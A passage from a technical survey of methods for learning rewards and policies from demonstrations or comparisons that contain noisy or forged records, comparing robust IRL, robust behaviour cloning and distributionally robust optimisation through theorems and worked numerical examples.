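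Suppose a demonstrator takes an action that is worse than the only alternative by 10. The probability of this action is 0.000045 under the ordinary model with β = 1, and about 0.058 under the sparse-noise model, averaged over a Laplace prior with a rate of 1.5. If the gap grows from 10 to 20, the log-likelihood falls by another 10 in the ordinary model but only by about 0.4 in the sparse-noise model. Distorting the reward to explain one bad action therefore improves the likelihood little under the sparse-noise model.

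The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the reliability of each action and re-estimating the reward. Actions that look poor under the current reward get low reliability estimates, and therefore less weight when the reward is re-estimated. Zheng and colleagues do not prove how close the resulting reward is to the true one.

The prior takes the place of knowing the contamination fraction η, and the estimate can depend heavily on the prior. In the two-option example, 5.95 per cent of the recorded choices were B after the forgery. At the true weight of 4.60, the sparse-noise model with the same Laplace prior gives B a probability of about 10 per cent. This is higher than the recorded share, so the fit raises the weight. The resulting maximum-likelihood weight is nearly 10, more than twice the true value, whereas the ordinary estimate was too low. Longer tasks provide more evidence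 about the reward, because the same reward has to explain actions in many states.

Zheng and colleagues measured the error of the recovered reward directly in their grid-world experiments, which is unusual in this literature. They drew each trajectory's reliability at random, around 0.1 for a tenth of the trajectories and around 0.9 for the rest. Their method had a lower mean squared reward error than both ordinary Bayesian IRL, which trusts all demonstrations equally, and a version with a Gaussian prior. It was also the best at identifying the unreliable trajectories. However, the demonstration errors were random and came from the same kind of noise that the method assumes.

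Another test used more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, in an area with about 500 road segments. A tenth of the training trips were obvious detours or trips without a passenger, when drivers look for customers rather than the quickest route. The method predicted held-out passenger trips better than the methods it was compared with. As with the Pittsburgh taxi data, the true reward is unknown, so this test measured only prediction loss.

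A coherent forgery can defeat the method if some reward explains both it and the genuine data. With the mirrored demonstrations, a reward for reaching either goal might make all 286 look sensible, and then the method wouldn't lower any of their reliabilities. If the reward can't fit both groups, the method has to treat one as errors, usually the smaller one.

### Limits on how bad each demonstrator is

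Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a noise model. They assume instead that the user can state, for each demonstrator k, the largest amount bₖ by which that demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour. Let dₖ be the share of time the demonstrator spends on each state–action pair, with later steps discounted. The return under a reward r is then r·dₖ. The feasible reward set contains every r for which

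max r·d − r·dₖ ≤ bₖ for every demonstrator k,

where the maximum runs over all behaviours d that are possible in the environment. With bₖ = 0, the demonstrator must be optimal. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state–action pairs. They show that the conditions are equivalent to a set of linear constraints, so a linear program can search the set.

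Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below a threshold: the share of time the new demonstrator spends on pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 20 per cent of its time on other pairs, a bound below 0.002 is enough.

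They measure error by the gap, which is the most that d*, the behaviour of a perfect demonstrator whom the learner never observes, can fall short of the best possible return under any reward still in the feasible set. If an observed demonstrator has bound b and its behaviour differs from d* by D (the sum of the absolute differences), the gap is at most D + b. This holds because the observed demonstrator loses at most b under any feasible reward, and switching from its behaviour to d* changes the return by at most D, since no single reward exceeds 1.

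A further theorem covers the case where no demonstrator is nearly optimal. It requires the demonstrators' constraints together to rule out every reward under which d* is badly misjudged. A poor demonstrator's constraint can help with this if the stated bound is tight, so an accurate statement of how bad a demonstrator is can be as informative as a good demonstration.

These theorems give a worst-case guarantee about rewards, which no other method in this section provides. But even when the gap is zero, meaning that every remaining reward makes the right behaviour optimal, the set still contains the constant reward, which makes all behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the greatest advantage over a baseline policy believed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

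They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move the agent to another square. The demonstrators differed in which portals they knew how to use. Each supplied 100 trajectories, with a stated bound of 0.1. The table shows how far optimal behaviour fell short under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
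|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the upper half of the table, the twentieth demonstrator knows every portal and so is optimal. In the lower half, every demonstrator ignores 19 of the 20 portals. Maximum-entropy IRL fits their average behaviour, so it hardly benefits from more demonstrators. Kim and colleagues also prove that the error of maximum-entropy IRL can stay above a fixed constant on data for which their own bound is arbitrarily small.

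A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and five demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. The trained model preferred the correct sequence of tool calls to a nearly correct one 70.2 per cent of the time on average, against 32.3 per cent for the maximum-entropy version. A constant reward would have scored 50 per cent.

All of this depends on the stated bounds being true. If a forger supplies the mirrored demonstrations and claims to be optimal, the true reward violates the forger's constraint and is excluded from the set, however many honest demonstrators there are. In this respect the method is more fragile than one that averages over demonstrators.

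Forged trajectories in an honest demonstrator's record do less harm if the forged share, η, is known. Replacing a share η of the record changes r·dₖ by at most η, because no reward exceeds 1. Adding η to the demonstrator's bound therefore keeps the true reward in the set, ignoring sampling error, but makes the set larger. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance. This may work well in practice, but the theorems no longer apply if the tightened bounds exclude the true reward.

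### Weighting demonstrations by entropy

Imitating a demonstrator does not require inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to the recorded states and actions. Robust versions are designed to keep bad records from influencing that policy.

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to M, the minimum number of demonstrations that the user is willing to trust. For any choice of weights there is a policy with the greatest entropy among those that match the weighted average features. Hussein and colleagues look for the weights that make this greatest entropy as small as possible:

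minimise over w: the maximum over π of H(π), subject to matching the w-weighted features.

The reasoning is that a demonstration contradicting the others makes the fitted policy less predictable, which raises its entropy. The optimization problem is not convex, so the solver may stop at a suboptimal solution, and the paper proves no theorem about the resulting policy.

In a 5 × 5 grid world, two correct demonstrations gave a policy with 100 per cent accuracy. When Hussein and colleagues added an adversarial demonstration, the method gave it a weight of 0, and accuracy fell to 83 per cent. When they instead added three random demonstrations, outnumbering the correct ones, the method gave all three a weight of 0, and accuracy was 92 per cent. In two standard control tasks, Mountain Car and Acrobot, they made adversarial demonstrations by swapping the expert's actions. Performance did not drop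 much until these outnumbered the correct demonstrations, then fell to an almost random level.

Hussein and colleagues criticise the sparse-noise model of Zheng and colleagues for relying on a task-dependent prior, tolerating at most 10 per cent random noise, and being unable to handle structured adversarial behaviour. Their own method also has trouble with structured behaviour, because low entropy indicates consistency, not quality. Suppose that in each genuine demonstration the driver passes a junction many times and takes route A nine times out of ten, while in the forged ones the driver always takes route C. The entropy at the junction is 0.33 for the genuine demonstrations and 0 for the forged ones. If this junction were the whole task and M were no larger than the number of forged demonstrations, the optimal solution would put all the weight on the forgeries, even if most of the data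 were genuine.

### A loss that cancels wrong labels

Adversarial imitation methods, including the one by Fu and colleagues, train a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the recorded behaviour. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020) show that when some of the recorded behaviour comes from a non-expert, the policy learns a mixture of the expert's and non-expert's behaviour. In each state, it follows the non-expert with a probability equal to the non-expert's share of the recorded visits to that state.

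This share can be much larger than η. Suppose that η = 0.1 and that the expert spends 1 per cent of the time at the edge of a cliff, while the non-expert spends 20 per cent there. Of all records, 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.020 then come from the non-expert at the edge, and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 come from the expert at the edge. The policy therefore copies the non-expert 0.020 / 0.029 ≈ 69 per cent of the time there.

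As a remedy, Tangkaratt and colleagues propose a different loss for the classifier. The classifier gives each state–action pair a score g, which should be high for expert behaviour. The loss is ℓ(g) for pairs labelled "expert" and ℓ(−g) for pairs labelled "non-expert". It is symmetric if ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals a constant c for every score. The loss 1/(1 + exp(g)) is symmetric, unlike the usual logistic loss.

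Let E be the average of ℓ(g) over true expert pairs and N the average over true non-expert pairs. The recorded data all carry the label "expert", but only a share 1 − η of them deserve it. The comparison data carry the label "non-expert", but as the learner's policy improves, a share q of them comes to look like expert behaviour. With a symmetric loss, the average loss over both groups is

c/2 + ½(1 − η − q)(E − N).

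The wrong labels only change the factor in front of E − N. As long as 1 − η is greater than q, the classifier that minimises this expression would also be best with correct labels. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that η is below 0.5, and keep q at or below 0.5 by taking half of the comparison data from non-expert behaviour. The learner therefore requires a majority of good data but not the value of η.

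The policy that does best against this classifier is provably the expert's. The proof assumes that the learner's behaviour is always some mixture of the expert's and the non-expert's, and that pure samples of non-expert behaviour are available. In practice there are no such samples, so the algorithm splits the record in half, trains a classifier on each half, and uses each classifier to select pairs that look non-expert for training the other. The proof does not cover mistakes in this selection.

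In four simulated robot tasks, Tangkaratt and colleagues mixed 10,000 state–action pairs from an expert with up to 7,500 from weaker versions of the same policy. Their method did best when the nominal share of weak data was 20 to 40 per cent, but ordinary adversarial imitation tended to do better on clean data. Replacing the symmetric loss with a logistic loss, or using a single classifier, made the method worse.

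The policy learns from a reward that the algorithm computes from the classifier's score. But that score measures how closely a pair resembles expert behaviour rather than what the expert wants, and Tangkaratt and colleagues discard the classifier after training. In theory, the method can handle competent-looking forgeries if they are a minority. In practice, it may score them as expert behaviour and put the expert's own rare manoeuvres among the non-expert examples. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the weak policies they used were only worse at the same task.

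### Medians instead of averages

A single extreme value can move an average far, but moving a median far requires control of about half the values. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, use this difference to defend against an adversary who can overwrite any share η of the recorded state–action pairs with anything.

They randomly divide the record into batches of at most 1/(3η) pairs. With η = 0.1, a batch can have three pairs, so 60,000 pairs make 20,000 batches. The adversary controls 6,000 pairs and can spoil at most 6,000 batches, or 30 per cent. In general, at least two thirds of the batches are completely clean, so the median over batches lies within the range of the clean values.

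The learner then compares policies by their losses on these batches. Let ℓⱼ(π) be the average negative log-likelihood of batch j under the policy π. The robust policy is the solution to

minimise over π: the maximum over π′ of the median over j of ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′).

In words, it is the policy that trails its strongest competitor by the smallest margin on the median batch. The batch size depends on η, so the user needs to know at least an upper limit on η. Liu and colleagues allow any η below 0.5, but their construction works only up to one third, because above that the permitted batch size is less than one pair.

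Their main theorem assumes a finite set of candidate policies Π that contains the expert's. With high probability, the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, is at most a constant times

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

where N is the number of recorded pairs, δ sets the permitted probability of failure, and τ is the final value of the objective. The first term vanishes as the data grow. The second does not, because τ includes a part proportional to η, plus whatever error remains from imperfect optimisation. Ignoring constants, η = 0.05 permits a typical distance of √0.05, or about 0.22. The unavoidable error in the two-option example was much smaller, at most 0.026.

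A second theorem bounds the regret by the square root of the same expression, divided by (1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99, this division multiplies the square root by 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100, and the bound already reaches 100 when τ is 0.0001. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales, but its bound is too loose to be useful for long tasks.

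The experimental results were much better than these bounds suggest. Liu and colleagues used four simulated robots and 60,000 recorded pairs. They altered the actions in up to 20 per cent of the pairs, setting the actions to their extreme values or drawing them at random. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly, while the robust version stayed close to the expert's performance. They solved the minimax problem with a heuristic that follows the gradient on the median batch, so the theorem applies to the result only to the extent that the final objective value is small.

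Unlike most of the alternatives, this guarantee holds whatever the forged data look like. A forger can't weaken it by imitating the expert closely, because the theorem already allows for the worst choice of data. But the theorem bounds only the average error over the expert's states, so the error can still be large in a state that the expert rarely enters. The theorem also doesn't bound the error in the reward, and in the two-option example that error had no upper limit.

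### Using trusted demonstrations

If the user can vouch for a few demonstrations, the learner can compare the others with them. *Divide and Repair* (Dasgupta, 2023) compares parts of demonstrations, since an adversary may alter only the beginning or end of a task. The method cuts every trajectory into two or three parts and measures how much each part differs from the trusted ones. It uses two measures, the overlap in states and actions and the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a walker and a dog follow two paths from start to finish without turning back. A classifier accepts or rejects each part using both measures. The learner then trains a separate policy, known as an option, on the accepted data for each part of the task and links the options into a complete policy.

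A new and better way of doing the task would also differ from the trusted demonstrations, so Dasgupta's method overrides a rejection if the demonstration's total reward is close to that of a trusted one. This check and the labelling of the classifier's training examples both require the true reward. The method is therefore no use for IRL, where the reward is what has to be inferred.

Dasgupta tested the method on LunarLander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The classifier was right 69 to 75 per cent of the time and accepted fewer than 10 per cent of the adversarial trajectories. In the most heavily altered data with changes near the end, where 90 per cent of trajectories had 90 per cent of their actions changed, the repair raised the median score from −528.20 to 268.76. But this is little evidence that salvaging parts of trajectories helps. Whenever the classifier rejected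 both halves, the final score was exactly 268.76, presumably because the learner then had only the trusted data. In a case where it kept the first half, the score was only slightly better, at 277.37. Dasgupta proves that a worse policy must produce trajectories that differ from a better policy's, but acknowledges that a smart adversary could design attacks to get past the classifier.

In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) need only the trusted trajectories, not the reward. They train a classifier to tell trusted trajectories from those in the main data set. A trajectory that the classifier gives probability p of being trusted gets the weight p/(1 − p), capped at C, in behaviour cloning. With a perfect classifier, this weight is the trajectory's frequency in clean data divided by its frequency in the mixed data. If a fraction η = 0.4 of the main data set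 is bad and the bad trajectories never resemble the good ones, each good trajectory gets a weight of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and each bad one a weight close to 0.

Pandian and Baheri's theorem bounds the difference between the weighted loss and the loss on clean data. The bound does not depend on η if C is at least 1/(1 − η) and the lower limit on the weights is small enough. They set C = 2, which meets the first condition only up to η = 0.5. The bound also includes the classifier's average error multiplied by (1 + C)², which is 9 for C = 2. An average error of 0.11 is enough to make the bound as large as the greatest possible loss, and therefore uninformative. Forgeries that closely resemble the trusted data are likely to cause such errors.

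In standard simulated control tasks, the method kept more than 80 per cent of its performance with up to 60 per cent contamination, while ordinary cloning kept about half. The trusted set was fairly large, at 20 per cent of the expert trajectories. Pandian and Baheri altered the data with random noise, shuffled transitions and inverted rewards, but did not test forgeries designed to look genuine, such as those in Alipanah's attack. A trusted set should make the mirrored block-pushing demonstrations easy to detect, because it shows where the real goal is.

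The same weights could be used in maximum-entropy IRL, since its log-likelihood is also a sum over demonstrations. If that log-likelihood were bounded as the theorem requires, the theorem would limit the prediction loss of the recovered reward. It would not limit the error in the reward itself, because when the demonstrator is very consistent, even a little remaining forged data can change the reward a lot.

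## How distributionally robust optimisation differs from cleaning contaminated data

The methods in the previous section reduce the influence of records that look wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps every record and finds an estimate that would still do well if the data had come from a somewhat different distribution. The two approaches use similar mathematics but can move the estimate in opposite directions on the same data.

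### The worst case over an ambiguity set

Let ℓ(θ, z) be the loss of an estimate θ on an observation z. Ordinary fitting picks the θ with the smallest average loss over the records. DRO solves

minimise over θ: the maximum over Q in B of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)],

where E_Q is the average when z comes from the distribution Q, and the ambiguity set B contains distributions close to the data. In maximum-entropy IRL, θ would be the reward weights, z a recorded path, and ℓ the path's negative log-likelihood.

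*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the usual choices of B. An early one, from the 1950s, contains every distribution with roughly the right mean and variance. Many of these look nothing like the data, so the estimate can be far too cautious. Most later work uses a ball around the data. A φ-divergence ball allows only the weights of the records to change, while a Wasserstein ball also allows their values to change, as long as the average distance moved is at most the radius ε.

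The guarantee behind DRO takes one line to prove. Let V(θ) be the worst-case loss of θ over B, and θ̂ the estimate that minimises it. If the true distribution P is in B, then

E_P[ℓ(θ̂, z)] ≤ V(θ̂),

because a maximum over B is at least as large as the value at any one member. The left side is unknown, but the right side can be computed from the data, so V(θ̂) is a certificate for the unseen loss.

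If the Wasserstein ball contains P, the true loss of θ̂ exceeds that of the best estimate θ* by at most 2εL*. Here L* is the Lipschitz constant of ℓ(θ*, z), the most it can change per unit of distance in z. Every distribution in the ball is within 2ε of P, so the average of ℓ(θ*, z) differs by at most 2εL* between P and any member of the ball. The bound then follows from V(θ̂) ≤ V(θ*). *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) gives a general version of this argument. The bound depends on the Lipschitz constant only at θ*, so it can be small even if the loss at other candidates is very sensitive to the data.

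This bounds the loss but does not directly bound the distance between θ̂ and θ*. Bounding the distance also requires the expected loss to curve upwards around θ*. If its curvature is at least c in every direction, the distance is at most 2√(εL*/c). For maximum-entropy IRL, c is the smallest variance of the path features in any direction. A very consistent demonstrator's paths vary little, so c is close to zero and the bound on the reward weights is too loose to be useful, although the guarantee on prediction loss still holds.

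### From a Wasserstein ball to a penalty

The maximum over a Wasserstein ball looks hard to compute, since the ball contains infinitely many distributions. Duality reduces it to a problem with one extra variable. Imagine an adversary who moves each record zᵢ to a new position z′ and pays a price λ per unit of distance. For any λ ≥ 0, the worst-case loss is at most

λε + the average over i of max over z′ of [ℓ(θ, z′) − λ‖z′ − zᵢ‖].

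The bound holds because, for any permitted way of moving the records, the average loss equals the average of (loss − λ × distance) plus λ times the average distance. The first term is at most the average of the maxima, and the second is at most λε. Under very mild conditions, the bound is an equality at the best value of λ, so one can minimise it over λ instead of searching the ball.

Now suppose that ℓ is convex in z with Lipschitz constant L, and that z can be anywhere in space. If λ is at least L, moving a record never pays, because the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance. The bound is then the average loss plus λε, which is smallest at λ = L. If λ is below L, there is a direction in which the loss eventually rises faster than the price, so the adversary's gain is infinite. The minimum is therefore exactly

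average loss + εL.

For predictors that depend on w·x, L is a constant times the length of w, so robustness to small movements of the data is the same as penalising large weights. If the loss is the absolute error |w·x − y|, w has length 3 and ε = 0.1, the worst case adds 0.3 to the loss. Blanchet and colleagues list several standard methods that are DRO in this sense, including the square-root LASSO, which uses the squared error and a squared cost of movement.

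The penalty may overstate the worst case if the data are bounded, and the worst case is infinite if the loss grows faster than distance. With squared error, for example, moving a share s of the data by ε/s keeps the average movement at exactly ε but adds roughly s × (ε/s)² = ε²/s to the loss, which grows without bound as s shrinks.

Maximum-entropy IRL is an especially simple case. The loss of a path is log Z(w) − w·f(ζ), which is linear in the path's features with slope w. If the recorded feature vectors can move anywhere, the worst-case loss is

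log Z(w) − w·f̄ + ε‖w‖,

where f̄ is the average feature vector in the data. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the model's expected features no longer equal f̄ but miss it by exactly ε, unless the best weights are zero. The penalty doesn't reduce the influence of forged records on f̄.

### Alterations before and after estimation

Blanchet and colleagues distinguish DRO from robust statistics by when the data change. A fitted model can fail because there were too few records, because conditions changed after fitting, or because the records were already contaminated. DRO addresses the first two problems, and robust statistics addresses the third.

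The order of events determines the form of the optimisation. In DRO, the statistician commits to an estimate and an adversary then picks the distribution on which it will be used. The statistician therefore minimises a maximum. In robust statistics, the adversary has already acted, and the statistician can examine the result and try to undo the damage. One way to do this is to look for the nearby distribution that the model fits best:

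minimise over θ: the minimum over Q in R of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)].

Here R is a set of distributions that the data might have had before contamination. The reasoning is that genuine records are consistent with one another and contaminated ones aren't, so a favourable reweighting of the data is likely to be closer to the truth.

DRO over a φ-divergence ball has the opposite effect on the weights. For a small ball, Blanchet and colleagues show that a record's worst-case weight rises or falls in proportion to how far its loss is above or below the average. The worst-case loss is then approximately the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. This can protect a minority whom the model serves badly, since their records have high losses, but forged records usually have high losses too and so also gain weight.

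Suppose a commuter records five journeys of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 62 minutes, and we want to estimate a typical journey time using squared error. We can weight the records differently, as long as none gets more than a quarter of the total weight. The weights that give the lowest error leave out the 62-minute journey, and the weights that give the highest error leave out the record closest to the estimate.

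| Method | Estimate (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 28 |
| Most favourable weights (trimming) | 19.5 |
| Least favourable weights (DRO) | 29.75 |
| Least favourable weights with no cap (DRO) | 40 |

Trimming and the first DRO estimate use the same set of permitted weights and differ only in whether the inner step minimises or maximises over them. If the 62 was a mistyped 26, the true average is 20.8, so trimming is off by 1.3 minutes and DRO by almost 9. If the 62 was a genuine day of roadworks and such days may become more common, trimming discards the information that matters. Under the least favourable permitted weights, trimming's mean squared error is 453, compared with 347 for DRO and 350 for the ordinary average.

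The median is another estimate of the favourable kind. Blanchet and colleagues describe a result by Jiang and Xie in which the weights ωᵢ can vary as long as the sum of 1/ωᵢ is n². The best weights are inversely proportional to each record's distance from the estimate, which turns the weighted squared error into the square of the average absolute error. The median, which is 20 here, minimises this error.

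Optimising over a Wasserstein ball doesn't always pull the estimate towards the outlier. With absolute error, the Lipschitz constant is 1 for every estimate, so the penalty is the same for all of them and the best estimate is still the median. Ordinary fitting with absolute error also gives the median, so the protection against the outlier comes entirely from the choice of loss.

### Opposite corrections to a recovered reward

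In the two-option example, forged Bs lowered the recorded share of A from 99 to 94.05 per cent. Suppose the learner allows the share to differ from the record by up to 5 percentage points. With logarithmic loss, DRO fits the reward to the share in this range that makes the choice least predictable, while the favourable approach fits it to the share that makes the choice most predictable.

| Method | Share of A fitted | Estimated weight (true: 4.60) | Extra prediction loss |
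|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 94.05% | 2.76 | 0.033 |
| DRO | 89.05% | 2.10 | 0.081 |
| Most favourable share | 99.05% | 4.65 | 0.00001 |

DRO moves the weight further from the truth, but its guarantee holds. The argument above bounds the extra prediction loss at 2 × 0.05 × 4.60 = 0.46.

How well the favourable approach works depends on which records are false. If the forged 5 per cent had all been As, the same data would have come from a demonstrator who picks A 93.7 per cent of the time, with a true weight of 2.71. The favourable estimate of 4.65 would then be the worst of the three, with an extra prediction loss of 0.066, compared with 0.013 for DRO.

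Robust maximum-entropy behaviour cloning, Hussein and colleagues' method for weighting demonstrations by entropy, also belongs to the favourable family. The greatest entropy consistent with a set of features equals the smallest average logarithmic loss that a maximum-entropy model can reach on them. Choosing the demonstration weights that minimise this entropy therefore minimises the loss over both the weights and the model, which is why very consistent forgeries can mislead the method.

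The favourable approach has good theory behind it when the clean data are well behaved. Blanchet and colleagues give a theorem for estimating the mean of a distribution whose tails are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution. The set R must contain only "resilient" distributions, in which deleting a small share of the data can't move the mean far. Ignoring constants, the error in the mean is then at most

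σ(η√log(1/η) + √(d/n)),

where σ is the scale of the data, d its dimension and n the number of records. No method can improve on how this depends on η, d and n. For a mean, the extra squared-error loss equals the squared distance from the true mean, so a guarantee on loss is also a guarantee on the estimate. Reward weights have no such identity.

In practice, the minimum inside a minimum is usually non-convex, while DRO often keeps the problem convex.

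DRO can still give a valid guarantee for contaminated data, because the proof only requires B to contain the true distribution and doesn't depend on when the data changed. But B may have to be large. If the 62 was really a 26, the true record is at a Wasserstein distance of 36/5 = 7.2 minutes, so ε must be at least 7.2 minutes to cover one typing error. With arbitrary outliers, no fixed radius is enough. A total variation ball with radius η would contain the true distribution, but it would also contain distributions with a share η of the data arbitrarily far away, so the worst-case loss could be infinite.

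### An ambiguity set that allows for outliers

Nietert and colleagues combine the two kinds of alteration in one ambiguity set. In their perturbation model, the true distribution first moves by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, and an adversary then replaces a share η (at most 0.49) of the data. They measure closeness by an outlier-robust Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest ordinary Wasserstein distance achievable by replacing a share η of one of the two distributions.

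The ambiguity set contains the distributions that are within ε of the record by this measure and have limited spread, such as a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Without this limit, the set would have the same problem as the total variation ball.

The proof shows that any two distributions in the set are fairly close in ordinary Wasserstein distance, and then applies the general DRO argument. Under the covariance limit, the extra loss compared with the best estimate is at most a constant times

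L*(ε + √(dη)).

Nietert and colleagues also prove that no method can beat this bound by more than a constant factor for every family of Lipschitz losses. Thinner tails reduce the second term to η√(d + log(1/η)). With η = 0.05 and d = 10, the term falls from 0.71 to 0.18, ignoring constants. If the best estimate's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, k replaces d in the original bound. For ordinary regression with absolute error, k is 1, and the second term becomes √0.05, or 0.22.

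Upper bounds on η, ε and the spread are enough for a valid guarantee, but loose bounds give a loose guarantee. To match the rates above, users must know the size of the Wasserstein shift and either η or the spread, up to constant factors.

Nietert and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 10 dimensions and up to 100 records. They shifted every output by 0.1 and, in a tenth of the records, multiplied the input by 8 and the output by −64. The method's extra loss was low when they assumed 10 or 20 per cent contamination, which is at least the true share. They designed the corruption to make the extra loss of standard Wasserstein DRO grow without limit as the multipliers increased, so the comparison shows a known weakness of standard Wasserstein DRO rather than its typical performance.

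In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that this method is better suited to outliers in future data than in the training data. They show that if ε shrinks to zero and the limit on spread is removed, a computable version of the method minimises the average loss over the worst 1 − η of the records. With η = 0.2, this gives the DRO estimate of 29.75 minutes in the commuting example, so the method would discard a good record and keep the outlier.

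The objection is weaker when the limit on spread is kept. Li and colleagues treat this limit as a computational aid and state the basic method without it, but Nietert and colleagues include it in their definition. In the commuting example, suppose we know that the root-mean-square distance from a central value of 20 minutes is at most 3 minutes. The 62-minute commute can then have a weight of only about 0.4 per cent, and the estimate is about 19.7 minutes. This protection comes from the limit on spread, so someone who knows little about the spread of the clean data gets little protection.

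The same applies to another of their examples, in which the worst-case squared error is infinite for a 1-Wasserstein ball. A covariance limit would make it finite, and the original paper assumes losses that grow no faster than the chosen Wasserstein distance allows. Their complaint that the error depends on the data's dimension holds for general losses, although the lower bound shows that this dependence is sometimes unavoidable.

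### Discarding outliers before taking the worst case

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), a 2021 method by Zhai and colleagues, combines a favourable choice of data with an unfavourable choice of distribution. It keeps the fraction 1 − η of the data that gives the smallest worst-case loss over a φ-divergence ball around the kept data. In the commuting example with η = 0.2, it would drop the value 62 and apply DRO to the other four journeys, giving 19.5.

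Li and colleagues state the guarantee for a version that protects every subgroup making up at least a share α of the population. If the root-mean-square loss on clean data is at most σ, the worst subgroup's loss exceeds the best achievable value by at most 4σ√η/α, where η is the contaminated share of the data. The average loss of such a subgroup can't exceed σ/√α in any case, so the bound is informative only when η is below α/16, which is 1.25 per cent for subgroups of 20 per cent. If higher moments of the loss are also limited, the bound shrinks faster as η falls.

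The guarantee applies to the exact solution, but the published algorithm may not find it. The algorithm repeatedly discards the records with the highest current loss and takes a step to reduce the loss on the rest. Li and colleagues construct a case where this makes the estimate worse. The clean data come from a normal distribution in d dimensions with mean zero, and all the outliers sit at one point at distance √d from the centre. In high dimensions, nearly all clean points are also about √d from the centre, so the outliers don't look extreme. The outliers shift the initial average towards them by η√d. Clean points on the opposite side then have the highest losses, so the algorithm discards them and the estimate can drift further towards the outliers.

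They also object that the guarantee relies on a limit on the moments of the loss rather than of the data. When estimating a mean with squared error, limiting the second moment of the loss amounts to limiting the fourth moment of the data. DORO's bound on the error in the mean is then of order η^(1/4), while robust statistics can achieve η^(3/4). Ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.32 and 0.03 when η = 0.01. Nietert and colleagues add that DORO doesn't protect against small changes to all the records.

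### Cleaning first, then hedging

Li and colleagues treat contamination and distribution shift as separate problems. An adversary inspects the clean records and replaces a share η < 1/2 of them with arbitrary data. The model later faces a distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the clean one, so the ambiguity set is centred on the clean distribution rather than the contaminated data. The problem reduces to ordinary robust estimation if there is no later shift, and to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation if there is no contamination.

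For a linear predictor whose loss is convex and has slope at most ζ, the worst-case average loss around the clean distribution is the clean average loss plus a Lipschitz penalty, εζ‖w‖. The penalty does not depend on the data, so only the average loss needs protection from outliers.

To provide this protection, Li and colleagues rewrite the average loss with one auxiliary variable for each record, which determines the record's influence on the weights w. The algorithm alternates between updating these variables and updating w. The updates to the auxiliary variables use the contaminated records unchanged, but a bad record can directly affect only its own variable. Updating w requires an average over all records, which the algorithm replaces with a robust mean. To compute this mean, it repeatedly finds the direction in which the records are most spread out and gives less weight to those furthest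 out in that direction.

With enough records (roughly d/η), the worst-case loss of the result is within a constant times

σζ‖w*‖√η

of the best possible, where w* is the best weight vector and σ² limits the variance of the inputs in every direction. This error doesn't depend on the dimension, and the labels can follow any pattern. More data won't remove it, however. The theorem also excludes squared error, for which the 1-Wasserstein worst case is infinite. The table compares the three approaches, with constants left out.

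| Method | Alterations covered | Error in loss | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | Shift of ε and replacement of a share η | L*(ε + √(dη)) | Known limit on covariance; Lipschitz loss for the best estimate |
| DORO, subgroup version | Share η of outliers, then a change in subgroup sizes | σ√η/α | Limited second moment of the loss; exact solution |
| Cleaning before DRO (Li and colleagues) | Replacement of a share η, then a shift of ε | σζ‖w*‖√η | Linear predictor; convex Lipschitz loss; limited covariance |

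The error for the combined ambiguity set includes ε because it is measured by comparing losses on the true distribution. Li and colleagues compare worst-case losses around the clean distribution, so both losses already include the effect of ε.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) considers models of the time until an event such as death, for cases where the training data contain outliers and the mix of patients later changes.

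### What these methods would guarantee for a reward

Nietert and colleagues tested their method on regression and classification, and the theorem by Li and colleagues covers similar tasks. Learning a linear reward from pairwise comparisons has the same form. If x is the difference between two items' features and y is +1 or −1 depending on which one the rater preferred, the Bradley–Terry loss is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

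This is logistic regression, whose loss is convex with slope at most 1. The theorem therefore applies when an adversary has replaced a share η of the comparisons, as long as the feature differences have bounded covariance.

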